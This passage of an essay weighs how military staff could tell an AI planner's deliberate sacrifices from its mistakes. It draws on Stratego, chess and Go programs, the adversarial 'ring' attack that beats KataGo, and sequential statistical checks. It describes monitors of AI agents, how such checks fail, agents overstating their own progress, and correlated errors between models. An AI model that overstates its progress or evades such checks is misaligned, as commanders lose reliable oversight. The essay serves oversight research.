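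Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found no sign of more collapses than the forecasts implied in 1,848 football games, but they did find too many in 8,276 basketball games, where about 6.3% of games fell into a range that should have held at most 5%. Basketball teams that reached a 95% chance of winning for the first time went on to lose 6.5% of the time, while the forecasts at those moments implied 4.2%. Earlier researchers had checked the basketball forecasts update by update and found them broadly calibrated. A planner could pass the same check and still be overconfident in the lead-up to a disaster.

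### Who carries the plan on

A value function gives the reward a side can expect if it keeps acting in a particular way, so the value of a military position depends on who is acting. A commander may lose a campaign that the planner would win from the same position.

Chess offers the best measurements, because strong engines have evaluated millions of positions that people then played. With an advantage of +1.0, Stockfish has a 50% chance of beating its equal. If nearly all the other games are draws, which seems likely between engines of that strength, its average score is about 75%, counting a draw as half. Grandmasters with the same advantage score roughly 68%, according to a curve that the blogger jk_182 fitted in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* to about 4,500 recent tournament games between strong, closely matched players. Lichess's formula, based on players rated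 around 2300 on its site, gives 59%.

Another comparison seems to point the other way. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) analysed 2,400 games and found that humans who were ahead by at least +1.0 after each side had made 20 moves went on to win about 71% of the time, while engines did so only about 59% of the time. This is probably because an engine defending a bad position often holds a draw where a human would lose. Engines can therefore win less often from an advantage and still score better on average, because they seldom lose from there. The value of a position depends on the enemy as well as on whoever is carrying out the plan, and on whether the commander would accept a stalemate.

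*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) compared Stockfish, set to a rating of 1500, with people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess. Both started from positions with the same expected score, calibrated on engine games. From an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engine averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. From 0.75 at move 15, the engine averaged 0.67 and the humans 0.58. The average gap over all the positions compared was 0.08, and it tended to be larger late in the game and with bigger advantages.

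If the calibration were exact, the engine's 0.67 would have been close to 0.75, so the gap between engine and human is more reliable than either figure alone. A 1500 setting on an engine is also not necessarily the same strength as a 1500 rating on a website. Still, people fairly clearly had more trouble than the engine turning an advantage into a win, which Keren attributes to calculation errors and time pressure.

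A position that an engine evaluates as equal may still favour one side when people play it. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluated as equal at great depth. Lichess players had reached these positions a total of 16.1 million times in October 2025. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that results still favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points, and by 8 to 18 points in a few sharp openings.

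These leans were too consistent to be noise. When Park split the accounts into two separate groups, the lean in one group predicted the lean in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean it carried over fully. Games from June 2026 reproduced the pattern with a slope of 0.90. The side that did worse also spent more time thinking. This doesn't prove that the positions themselves are harder for one side, because some players may have studied those lines at home, and three-quarters of the data came from fast games.

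Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, offers a reason for such gaps. An engine evaluates a position as if both sides will always find the best move. Barthelemy models the chance that a player finds it as 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is how much better the best move is than the second best, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably see. He sets Δ₀ at one pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts.

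Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the alternative at each of eight successive turns, counting both sides. An expert finds each one about 99% of the time and all eight about 95% of the time. A beginner finds each one 62% of the time and all eight only about 2%. About 64% of roughly 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship had evaluations within a pawn of equal, the range where even experts had the most trouble in the model. These probabilities measure how hard the moves are to find, not who won.

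In all these comparisons, humans play humans and engines play engines. A commander who takes over from a planner still faces the same enemy, so the better human win rate against human defenders is not reassuring. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studies something closer to a handover. It observes that players often copy an engine's move and then can't follow it up. A strong move may leave a weaker partner with a good next move that the partner can't find. The researchers trained chess programs to win despite interruptions from weaker players, which discouraged such moves.

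An AI military planner faces the same choice if people might take over halfway because the enemy has jammed its communications or the commander has lost confidence in it. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of success if the planner runs it throughout, but only 40% if the staff take over. Plan B is simpler, and its chances are 70% and 60%. If the probability of a takeover is q, plan A's chance of success is (80 − 40q)% and plan B's is (70 − 10q)%. These are equal when q is one third, and plan B is better when q is higher.

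A planner that assumes it will stay in charge will always choose plan A, and its 80% estimate of the chance of winning will leave out the possibility that the commander takes over. If a planned loss alarms the commander into taking over, the chance of winning drops from 80% to 40% at that moment, even though the loss itself did not reduce it.

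## What superhuman game players have shown

The strongest game programs have won from positions that looked bad. Programs far stronger than any human have also rated a win as almost certain when they were about to lose.

### Behind in pieces and ahead in information

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board. Stratego is closer to war, where commanders have incomplete information about the enemy. Each player has 40 pieces, most of them soldiers ranked by strength, and secretly arranges them on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. The opponent sees where the pieces are but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures it if the Spy attacks first. Players usually win by capturing the enemy Flag.

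*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego by playing against itself. Over two weeks in April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against human players on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings.

In one game that it went on to win, DeepNash was behind by a 7 and an 8, two of the stronger pieces. But its opponent had exposed the 10, the 9, an 8 and two 7s, while DeepNash had revealed none of its remaining pieces and moved only two of them. DeepNash's value estimate was 0.403 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), which means about a 70% chance of winning if we ignore draws.

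DeepNash may have gained some of that information by losing the pieces. When an 8 runs into a 9, the 8 is lost but the 9 is revealed. Perolat and colleagues don't say whether DeepNash lost the pieces on purpose, or what its estimate was beforehand. If the estimate had been 85%, the position would be better described as a setback that DeepNash survived than as a sacrifice.

In another game, DeepNash also passed up a capture. Its 9 could have taken a 6, but the program gave that move no weight, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. A rival program, Celsius1.1, sometimes used a high-ranking piece to capture as much as it could early on. This occasionally won it a game, but DeepNash won 97.9% of the 800 games they played.

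Because Stratego pieces are hidden, a sound player also has to be unpredictable. Opponents would soon learn to predict a player who always did the same thing in the same situation. DeepNash therefore chooses partly at random, and its training aims at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. It usually puts its Flag on the back row, often behind Bombs, which stop most attackers, but occasionally it leaves the Flag without that protection. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, thinks this is right because it makes the Flag harder to find late in the game.

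In a single game, an unguarded Flag looks like negligence. Similarly, if a staff officer asked an AI military planner why it had left a depot unguarded this week, the true but unsatisfying answer might be that it has to do so occasionally and picked this week at random.

DeepNash also bluffed. It once chased an 8 with a Scout, which is only a 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent tried to capture the supposed 10 with the Spy and lost the Spy.

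DeepNash was not superhuman, and its 42 wins probably overstate its strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

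### A player that always seems lucky

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, and tested it against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could reuse any weakness he found. Over three weeks and 20 games, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4.

Luck is a poor explanation for this result. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had about 1 chance in 3,900 of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that had a winner. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer was learning as he went, but that should have helped him.

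Ataraxos estimated its expected score throughout the series, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, and Sokota and colleagues plotted the estimates for the games. But Ataraxos lost only once, which is too few losses to check whether the estimates were calibrated.

Strong players said that Ataraxos put valuable pieces near the front and its Flag in a back corner more often than people do, although humans consider that corner hard to defend. They thought some of its bluffs were too risky and some of its gambles arrogant. They also thought it was better than humans at playing with less information than its opponent and at rescuing bad positions. When it was behind, it stalled and pestered its opponent, which some of the players found rude.

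Odd behaviour from a program that is behind isn't always a sign of collapse. AlphaGo's strange late moves against Lee Sedol lost points, but Ataraxos's stalling seems to have been a reasonable way to avoid defeat.

Players also said that Ataraxos felt "preternaturally lucky". It always seemed to have the right piece in the right place, and its gambles kept working. Someone who watched a single game could reasonably have called this luck, which is implausible only because it continued over a long series. A commander is unlikely to see one planner run 20 campaigns, so for years the staff may attribute the planner's good gambles to luck when they work, and will think them reckless when they fail.

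### Investments that take dozens of moves to pay

AlphaZero made long-term sacrifices in chess, where both players can see the whole position. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In several games it gave up pawns or pieces with no forced way to win them back. In return it made its own pieces more active or restricted Stockfish's, and the benefit could take dozens of moves to show.

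These are what Spielmann called real sacrifices, because no human could calculate their results. They were probably real sacrifices for AlphaZero too. It examined about 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined about 60 million, so it depended much more on its learned judgement of which positions were good. The match shows that this judgement was excellent on average, but not that each sacrifice was sound.

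People can learn some of that judgement. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal calculations, without a starting list of ideas, for chess ideas that were new to humans but teachable. For each one they found, they collected positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's solutions, and gave them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters tried to solve positions before and after a learning phase.

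All four did better afterwards. Schut and colleagues rightly call the study preliminary and small. The four may have improved partly through practice at that type of puzzle. The researchers had also selected ideas that could be taught, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be. And the pupils were some of the best players alive, while few headquarters have staff that good in their own field.

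Still, the grandmasters learned from examples, without AlphaZero explaining its moves in words. A military staff might prepare for war in a similar way, by studying exercises where the planner gave up ground and what it gained in return. Officers who had seen twenty such cases would probably be less shocked by the next one, but they might also become too ready to accept a mistake that looked like one of these sacrifices.

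### Certain of winning until the last moment

KataGo is among the strongest Go programs in the world. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could query a copy of KataGo's neural network without limit, and its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

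The attacker was bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It had learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. Amateurs can see the danger and avoid it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that KataGo had many chances to save the stones and still gave itself a high chance of winning.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games it fluctuated widely before staying low. The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

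KataGo's temporal-difference errors were close to zero for most of the game, and nearly the whole −0.99 came at about the point when it could no longer do anything, so a commander watching its display would have seen no warning. AlphaGo's case was mild by comparison, with its estimated chance of winning staying at about 70% for eight moves after its mistake.

KataGo's 99% may still be a good forecast in ordinary games. Suppose it shows a 99% chance of winning in each of 100 games, and 5 of the opponents know the trick. If KataGo wins 99% of the ordinary games and 3% of the other five, it wins about 94 in total. The overall record would make the forecast look slightly overconfident, although it was nearly worthless in those five games. An enemy general is also looking for a trick that works. A planner's record against past opponents is therefore weaker evidence when the next opponent has studied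 the planner.

### More search and more training

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. When Wang and colleagues let it search 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Retraining also helped for a while. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. Within months the original attacker won none of 50 games against a retrained version, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

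In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own retraining, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo kept practising against new attackers. The third was to train a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the design KataGo shares with similar programs.

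None of the defences held. The table shows how often attackers won after training against each program or a close relative of it.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
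| KataGo, December 2023, retrained for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained for longer still | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One newly trained attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any attack that stayed the same, but new attacks kept working, and most were variations on the ring. People could see the resemblance and easily avoid each variation, while KataGo seemed to learn the particular shapes it had practised on and not the general idea. One attacker found a trick without a ring, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. That attacker won 91% of games against the December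 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

For a military planner, this would mean that fixing last month's mistake doesn't show the underlying weakness is gone, because the planner may only have learned not to lose one particular town in one particular way.

Other Go programs share the problem. The original attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should not beat a superhuman one at all. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would normally make a professional unbeatable. People have used similar attacks against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. A headquarters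 that uses one planner to check another may therefore miss weaknesses they share, at least if their developers trained them in similar ways.

The transformer program failed too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way these programs train, by playing against themselves. A program that only plays opponents of equal strength may rarely explore strange positions. Queen Mary University of London reports that programs trained in AlphaZero's style can develop blind spots even in Nim, a children's game with a complete mathematical solution.

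Search can even make a program worse. Ataraxos normally penalizes moves that its trained network considers unlikely. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it reached without search. On the usual rating formula, the version with unpenalized search would score about 11% against the version without search, although Sokota and colleagues warn that such ratings are only a rough guide in Stratego. They explain that the search found moves that exploited quirks in its simulated opponent that real opponents don't have. These moves resemble the overrated plans described in the previous section.

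### Shin Jin-seo's two extra stones

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in South Korea with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first game and won the other two. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he began the deciding game about 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning.

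The 99% estimate presumably came from a Go program, and it shows how much such an estimate depends on who carries out the rest of the plan. KataGo would almost never lose to an equally strong opponent from Shin's starting position. But Shin lost the first game badly with the same handicap, and KataGo had previously beaten professionals decisively after giving them two stones. Three games is a very small sample, but 99% was plainly too high for a human player.

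Shin avoided fights, built secure territory and held on to his lead, without needing the ring trick. KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, so it played below its full strength.

*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, says that when a Go program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human players are almost certain it has a reply ready, and this changes how they play. Their assumption is usually sensible, but KataGo had no reply ready when it left its ring of stones undefended against an attacker that amateurs could beat.

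The commentators on AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol also gave its odd moves the benefit of the doubt, and a planner's own staff could easily do the same.

### What does not carry over to war

The strongest objection to applying these results to war is that game programs learn under conditions no army can provide. The rules never change, the simulator matches the game exactly, practice takes few resources, and every game has a clear result.

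Fixed rules matter more than they may seem to. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes game programs, also trained against themselves, whose opponents could take away some of their available moves. The programs coped badly, and further training under attack did not restore their play. In one family of small poker games, removing carefully chosen moves went from 2.2 to 4.8 times as effective as removing random ones as the game became more complex. In war, moves often become unavailable because an enemy destroys a bridge, an ally closes its airspace, or a type of ammunition runs out. A modern planner might cope better, since these were small games and small programs, but a good sacrifice often depends on one particular follow-up remaining possible.

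The amount of practice is just as hard to match. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in a week of training, using a simulator designed to run about 10 million board updates a second. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a program for an online game in which players raise armies and try to capture the enemy general. After training on 260 billion simulated steps, the program beat the two best humans by 199 games to 70.

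A military planner can practise in simulated wars too, but somebody has to write the simulator, and it will contain guesses about how quickly troops tire or when a government gives up. If a guess is wrong, more practice won't correct it. The planner will become very good at fighting a war slightly different from the real one, and its percentage will apply to the simulated war. Sokota and colleagues so claim only that their methods bring practical AI within reach for many problems that have fast and accurate simulators.

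Value estimates can be trained in these games because each game has a clear winner. Training compares the network's forecast, such as a 70% chance of winning, with the result of each game, and over millions of games the forecasts can become accurate. Wars are rare, they often end in arrangements that both sides call a victory, and the results that matter may take years to appear. A planner might produce a 70% estimate as precise as DeepNash's with almost no record of real outcomes to support it.

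Also, lost pieces matter in a game only if they affect the result. DeepNash can lose a 7 and an 8 in Stratego and be no worse off if it still wins, but a military commander wants the soldiers to survive as well as to win.

### The case for taking the games seriously anyway

Games with hidden information answer part of this objection. In chess and Go, a machine's brilliant sacrifices could be attributed to its complete view of the game. DeepNash and Ataraxos played well while behind in material without that view. They had to estimate what a loss would reveal, what the opponent probably had and what the opponent would believe. Sokota and colleagues name military conflict as one of the settings where some participants know things that others don't.

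The techniques behind the Stratego program also seem fairly general. They produced leading programs for two card games: Hanabi, which is cooperative, and *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. Training the Stratego program cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. That makes it more plausible that people will try similar methods on realistic war games.

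The hidden information in Stratego is much more limited than in war, though. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange the pieces, but both players know which 40 pieces the enemy has. A general may face a weapon, an ally or a level of determination that the planner never considered. Hiding the enemy's pieces removes one important difference between games and war, but Stratego still has fixed rules, an exact simulator and a clear winner.

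The differences between games and war also don't weaken all the evidence equally. DeepNash, Ataraxos and AlphaZero learned to make successful sacrifices under ideal training conditions, so their success may not carry over to a planner that lacks those conditions. KataGo had the same conditions and was still more than 99% confident of winning just before disaster. A planner with a worse simulator and far less practice is unlikely to be safer. Tseng and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in general, and expect robustness to be even harder in open-ended applications than in Go.

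The planner would be harder to exploit if an enemy never got a copy of it, but it might still be vulnerable. The attacker trained against a copy of KataGo, but the Go expert needed only game records to learn the trick, and he could use it on programs he had no special access to. In war, an enemy would at least have a record of the planner's past operations.

Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Rings of stones are peculiar to Go, and Ataraxos or a military planner may not have a similar weakness. Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for one in Ataraxos and won a single game. But twenty games against one very good player are a much weaker test than KataGo had been through. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its weaknesses before the attacker did.

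Human oversight might have helped KataGo, which played alone. An amateur with the right to overrule its moves could have seen the danger to the ring and saved the stones while the display still showed a 99% chance of winning. But the same amateur would probably also have stopped AlphaGo from playing move 37.

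## Telling a sacrifice from a mistake while the plan is running

A setback makes it more likely that a plan is faulty, but how much more likely depends on how often sound plans also suffer setbacks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans and 100 of them are faulty, meaning they rest on a serious error. Setbacks occur in 90% of the faulty plans and, because of sacrifices or bad luck, in 30% of the sound ones. So 90 faulty plans and 270 sound ones have setbacks, and the chance that a plan with a setback is faulty is 90 out of 360, or 25%. The plan is still probably sound, even though nearly all faulty plans have setbacks too.

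Now suppose that the planner also forecast its losses and that a setback matches the forecast 80% of the time if the plan is sound but only 20% of the time if it is faulty.

| | Faulty plans | Sound plans | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Plans with a setback | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Setback matches the forecast | 18 | 216 | 8% |
| Setback does not match | 72 | 54 | 57% |

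These inputs are illustrative, and a real headquarters would have to estimate them from exercises. The starting figure matters a great deal. If 30% of the planner's plans were faulty instead of 10%, a setback would raise the chance of a fault to 56%, and even a matching forecast would only lower it to 24%. Two officers who start from different figures can therefore agree about everything that has happened in the field and still reasonably disagree about whether the plan is failing.

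The calculation is quicker in odds. A 25% chance that the plan is faulty is odds of 1 to 3. A mismatch is four times as common in faulty plans as in sound ones (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 3, or 57%. The multiplier is called the *likelihood ratio*, and it measures how informative a result is. If a result is equally common in faulty and sound plans, the ratio is 1 and the commander's estimate stays at 25%.

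### Repeating the check

A commander can repeat this step next week, starting from this week's odds. Statisticians call this sequential testing, and it began with a complaint from a US Navy captain during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, he objected that fixed-length weapons tests were wasteful because an experienced ordnance officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. The economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

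Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, gave a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides in advance how often each kind of wrong choice is tolerable. Suppose a staff will accept condemning 5% of sound plans and passing 10% of faulty ones. They multiply the likelihood ratios together as results come in, and stop at one of two limits:

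- They call the plan faulty when the product reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18.
- They call it sound when the product falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.105.

If the staff check one forecast a week, each mismatch multiplies the product by 4 and each match divides it by 4. They will condemn the plan once mismatches outnumber matches by three, and pass it once matches outnumber mismatches by two. A decision takes an average of 3.2 weeks for a sound plan and 4.5 weeks for a faulty one. They will condemn about 1.5% of sound plans and pass about 6% of faulty ones. Both error rates are lower than the staff asked for because the product moves in large steps and overshoots the limits.

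Checking often with an ordinary statistical test raises the risk of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on independent data, would wrongly flag a sound plan as failing at least once in two weeks about half the time. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes measures of evidence that stay valid however often someone checks them. The running product is one of these measures. If the plan is sound and the ratios are right, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

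*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents carrying out tasks. A second program scores each step, and the method converts the scores into an alarm with a controlled false-alarm rate. It works with any scoring program, but it needs data from finished runs with known outcomes. To keep false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful runs before it can raise any alarm. An army won't fight that many successful campaigns with one planner, and although exercises could supply the runs, the guarantee would then cover only operations that resemble the exercises.

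The weekly checks also have to be reasonably independent. If the planner has overestimated the enemy's fuel shortage, that single mistake might spoil five forecasts. The staff would then multiply by 4 five times and treat the result, 1,024, as near-certainty, even though they had found the same mistake five times.

Choosing what to check each week is harder for the staff than deciding how to add up the results. They have five main options, and each can fail.

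### Was the loss forecast, with its size and timing?

Comparing losses with the planner's forecast shows whether the planner expected them. A planner that expected to lose 400 soldiers on the ridge by Thursday, and did, has at least understood that part of the battle.

The easiest way to defeat this test is to forecast vaguely. Suppose the planner says only that the position will get worse before it gets better. Perhaps 98% of sound plans with setbacks would match that, and 95% of faulty ones. A match then lowers the chance of a fault from 25% to about 24%. If the forecast also gives no date for the improvement, it can't fail, because any further loss fits it and the improvement may still come later. A match is then no evidence that the plan is sound. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that if successful and failed runs produce the same pattern in their scores, no test based on that pattern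 can beat guessing.

A forecast is useful only if it could turn out wrong. Many faulty plans would miss a forecast of "between 300 and 500 casualties on the ridge, between Tuesday and Thursday." The range shouldn't be so narrow that most sound plans would miss it too. The staff also need to keep the original forecast, because if the planner revises it every night, the latest version will always fit the previous day's events fairly well. Keeping the original secret from the enemy is a separate difficulty.

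Even a precise match between forecast and outcome can mislead when the planner gave up the ground deliberately. If an army abandons a ridge, the enemy will probably take it, whether or not abandoning it was wise. The forecast should therefore cover what the loss is meant to achieve. In what Spielmann called a real sacrifice, the planner can't say exactly when the benefit will come, but it may be able to give the staff a forecast they can check, such as an 80% chance that enemy supply will fall below some level by 1 May if the plan is working.

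There is little direct evidence on how well this test works for AI planners. KataGo's games suggest that the test may reveal a mistake too late. KataGo clearly did not predict the capture of its ring of stones, so the capture would have been an obvious mismatch, but by then the game was lost.

### Did the planner's own estimate hold?

If the planner's estimate of its chance of success falls, it may have had bad luck or found a mistake in its plan. A steady estimate doesn't show that a loss is a sound sacrifice, because the planner may have made a mistake without detecting it, as AlphaGo and KataGo both did.

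Recent AI models are not much better at monitoring their own work. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models carry out household tasks in a simulated home. At every step, each model reported what it had achieved and whether it expected to succeed. The simulator sometimes caused problems without telling the model, for example by making it drop a tool.

Late in the tasks, the models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. Their forecasts of the final result stayed the same between consecutive reports 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of these unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. When a model wrongly reported that it had made progress, its confidence in an unchanged forecast rose on average.

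A falling estimate was more informative in some experiments than in others. When the models in Yang and colleagues' study did revise their forecasts, the new ones were much more accurate on average. But in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), falling confidence was almost no help in predicting failure. Three older models each judged software tasks while an agent built on the same model worked on them. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, confidence fell in 71% of cases for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the size of the fall had no clear connection with whether the agent succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell slightly further, on average, when the agent went on to succeed than when it failed.

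So the staff need to know how this planner's estimates behaved in the past. Suppose the estimates hold steady after 90% of setbacks in sound plans and 60% in faulty ones. A steady estimate then lowers the chance of a fault only from 25% to 18%, while a falling one raises it to 57%. If the planner is like Claude Opus 4.5 in that experiment, a falling estimate should worry the commander much less.

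These tasks were short, and household chores and software repairs are very different from war. But the models could at least see the dropped tool, while a military planner often has to wait for someone to report a setback.

### Did the enemy do what the plan needed?

Suppose an army gives up a ridge to draw the enemy's reserve away from a river crossing. The staff can check whether the reserve has moved. What they find is better evidence than the planner's opinion of its own plan, because it comes from outside the planner and bears directly on whether the loss achieved anything. Planners who follow the U.S. Army's deception manual already name the enemy decision they want and the signs that would reveal it.

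The test is most informative when the enemy would be unlikely to act that way if the plan were faulty. If the reserve moves to the ridge in 70% of sound plans and only 20% of faulty ones, seeing it move there lowers the chance of a fault from 25% to about 9%. But if this enemy always sends reserves to ground it has just captured, and so would move them to the ridge in 60% of faulty plans, the same sighting lowers the chance only to 22%.

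An enemy who suspects a trap can also defeat the test by moving a few noisy vehicles towards the ridge while leaving the reserve where it was. A planner that has been waiting for that movement may be easy to convince. KataGo's attacker won by letting KataGo build what looked like a strong position.

For some plans, the staff should check the physical result because there is no other sign to look for. A delaying withdrawal only has to slow the enemy, and a bombing campaign against radar stations only has to stop the radar from working.

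### Do the plan's assumptions still hold?

A plan may depend on a bridge standing, an ally keeping its airspace open and the enemy having only one armoured division nearby. The staff can list such assumptions before the operation and check them during it. These checks can reveal trouble before any losses occur, earlier than any other available warning.

It also detects when continuing may be wrong, which is slightly different from detecting an error in the original decision. If the ally closes its airspace, the planner may have judged the risk correctly and been unlucky.

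A long list of assumptions will nearly always contain one that has failed. If a plan has ten assumptions and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, all ten hold only 60% of the time. The planner therefore needs to say which assumptions must hold for the plan to work, and what it would do if each of the others failed. The larger danger is an assumption that nobody wrote down. KataGo would not have listed "my ring of stones is safe" as an assumption, because it did not detect any danger to the ring.

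The staff should check the list themselves rather than ask the planner to. The models in Yang and colleagues' experiment were fairly good at recognising real progress but often failed to notice when it was lost. DeepSeek picked up a mop and correctly reported progress, then dropped it and reported that nothing had changed, with 99% confidence both times. Another model noticed that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was in view on the floor.

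### Would independently built planners continue?

The remaining option is to show other planners the current position and ask whether they would continue. Hill and Blair propose a two-part version of this that borrows from field artillery.

*Calibration by consensus* follows the artillery practice of calculating firing data independently and firing only when the results match within a set tolerance. Several AI systems, built with different algorithms or training data, would analyse the same problem, and commanders would trust a plan when the systems converged on it. *Calibration by disagreement* follows adjustment of fire, in which gunners expect the first rounds to miss and use the size of the miss to correct their aim. When the systems disagreed, a person would investigate for a possible bias or data fault. Both checks would run at machine speed, so commanders would see only plans that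 had passed them.

The artillery comparison is weaker than it looks, because two gunnery teams are solving the same physics problem, which has one right answer, and an observer can see where the shell lands. Two planners might recommend different campaigns that are both good, and nobody knows how a campaign will turn out until it is over. That is a reason to ask the other planners a narrower question than Hill and Blair have in mind. They should be given the present position, without the first planner's estimate or the history of losses, and asked to estimate the chance of winning if the army continues and if it stops.

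The greater problem is that the planners may share a mistake, as did the Go programs that lost to the same ring attack. Wang and colleagues' original attacker rarely beat the programs it hadn't trained on, but those programs may have avoided building the ring, so the win rates don't show whether they would have noticed the danger if shown KataGo's position.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

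Research suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. If planners follow the same pattern, cross-checking will become less useful as they improve.

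Choosing models from different families helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, partly by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one such method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

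They give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The same formula applies to planners. Suppose two planners each make a serious error in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both err in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both err in 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.09, or about 3.3%, of cases. The second planner then errs in about a third of the cases where the first does.

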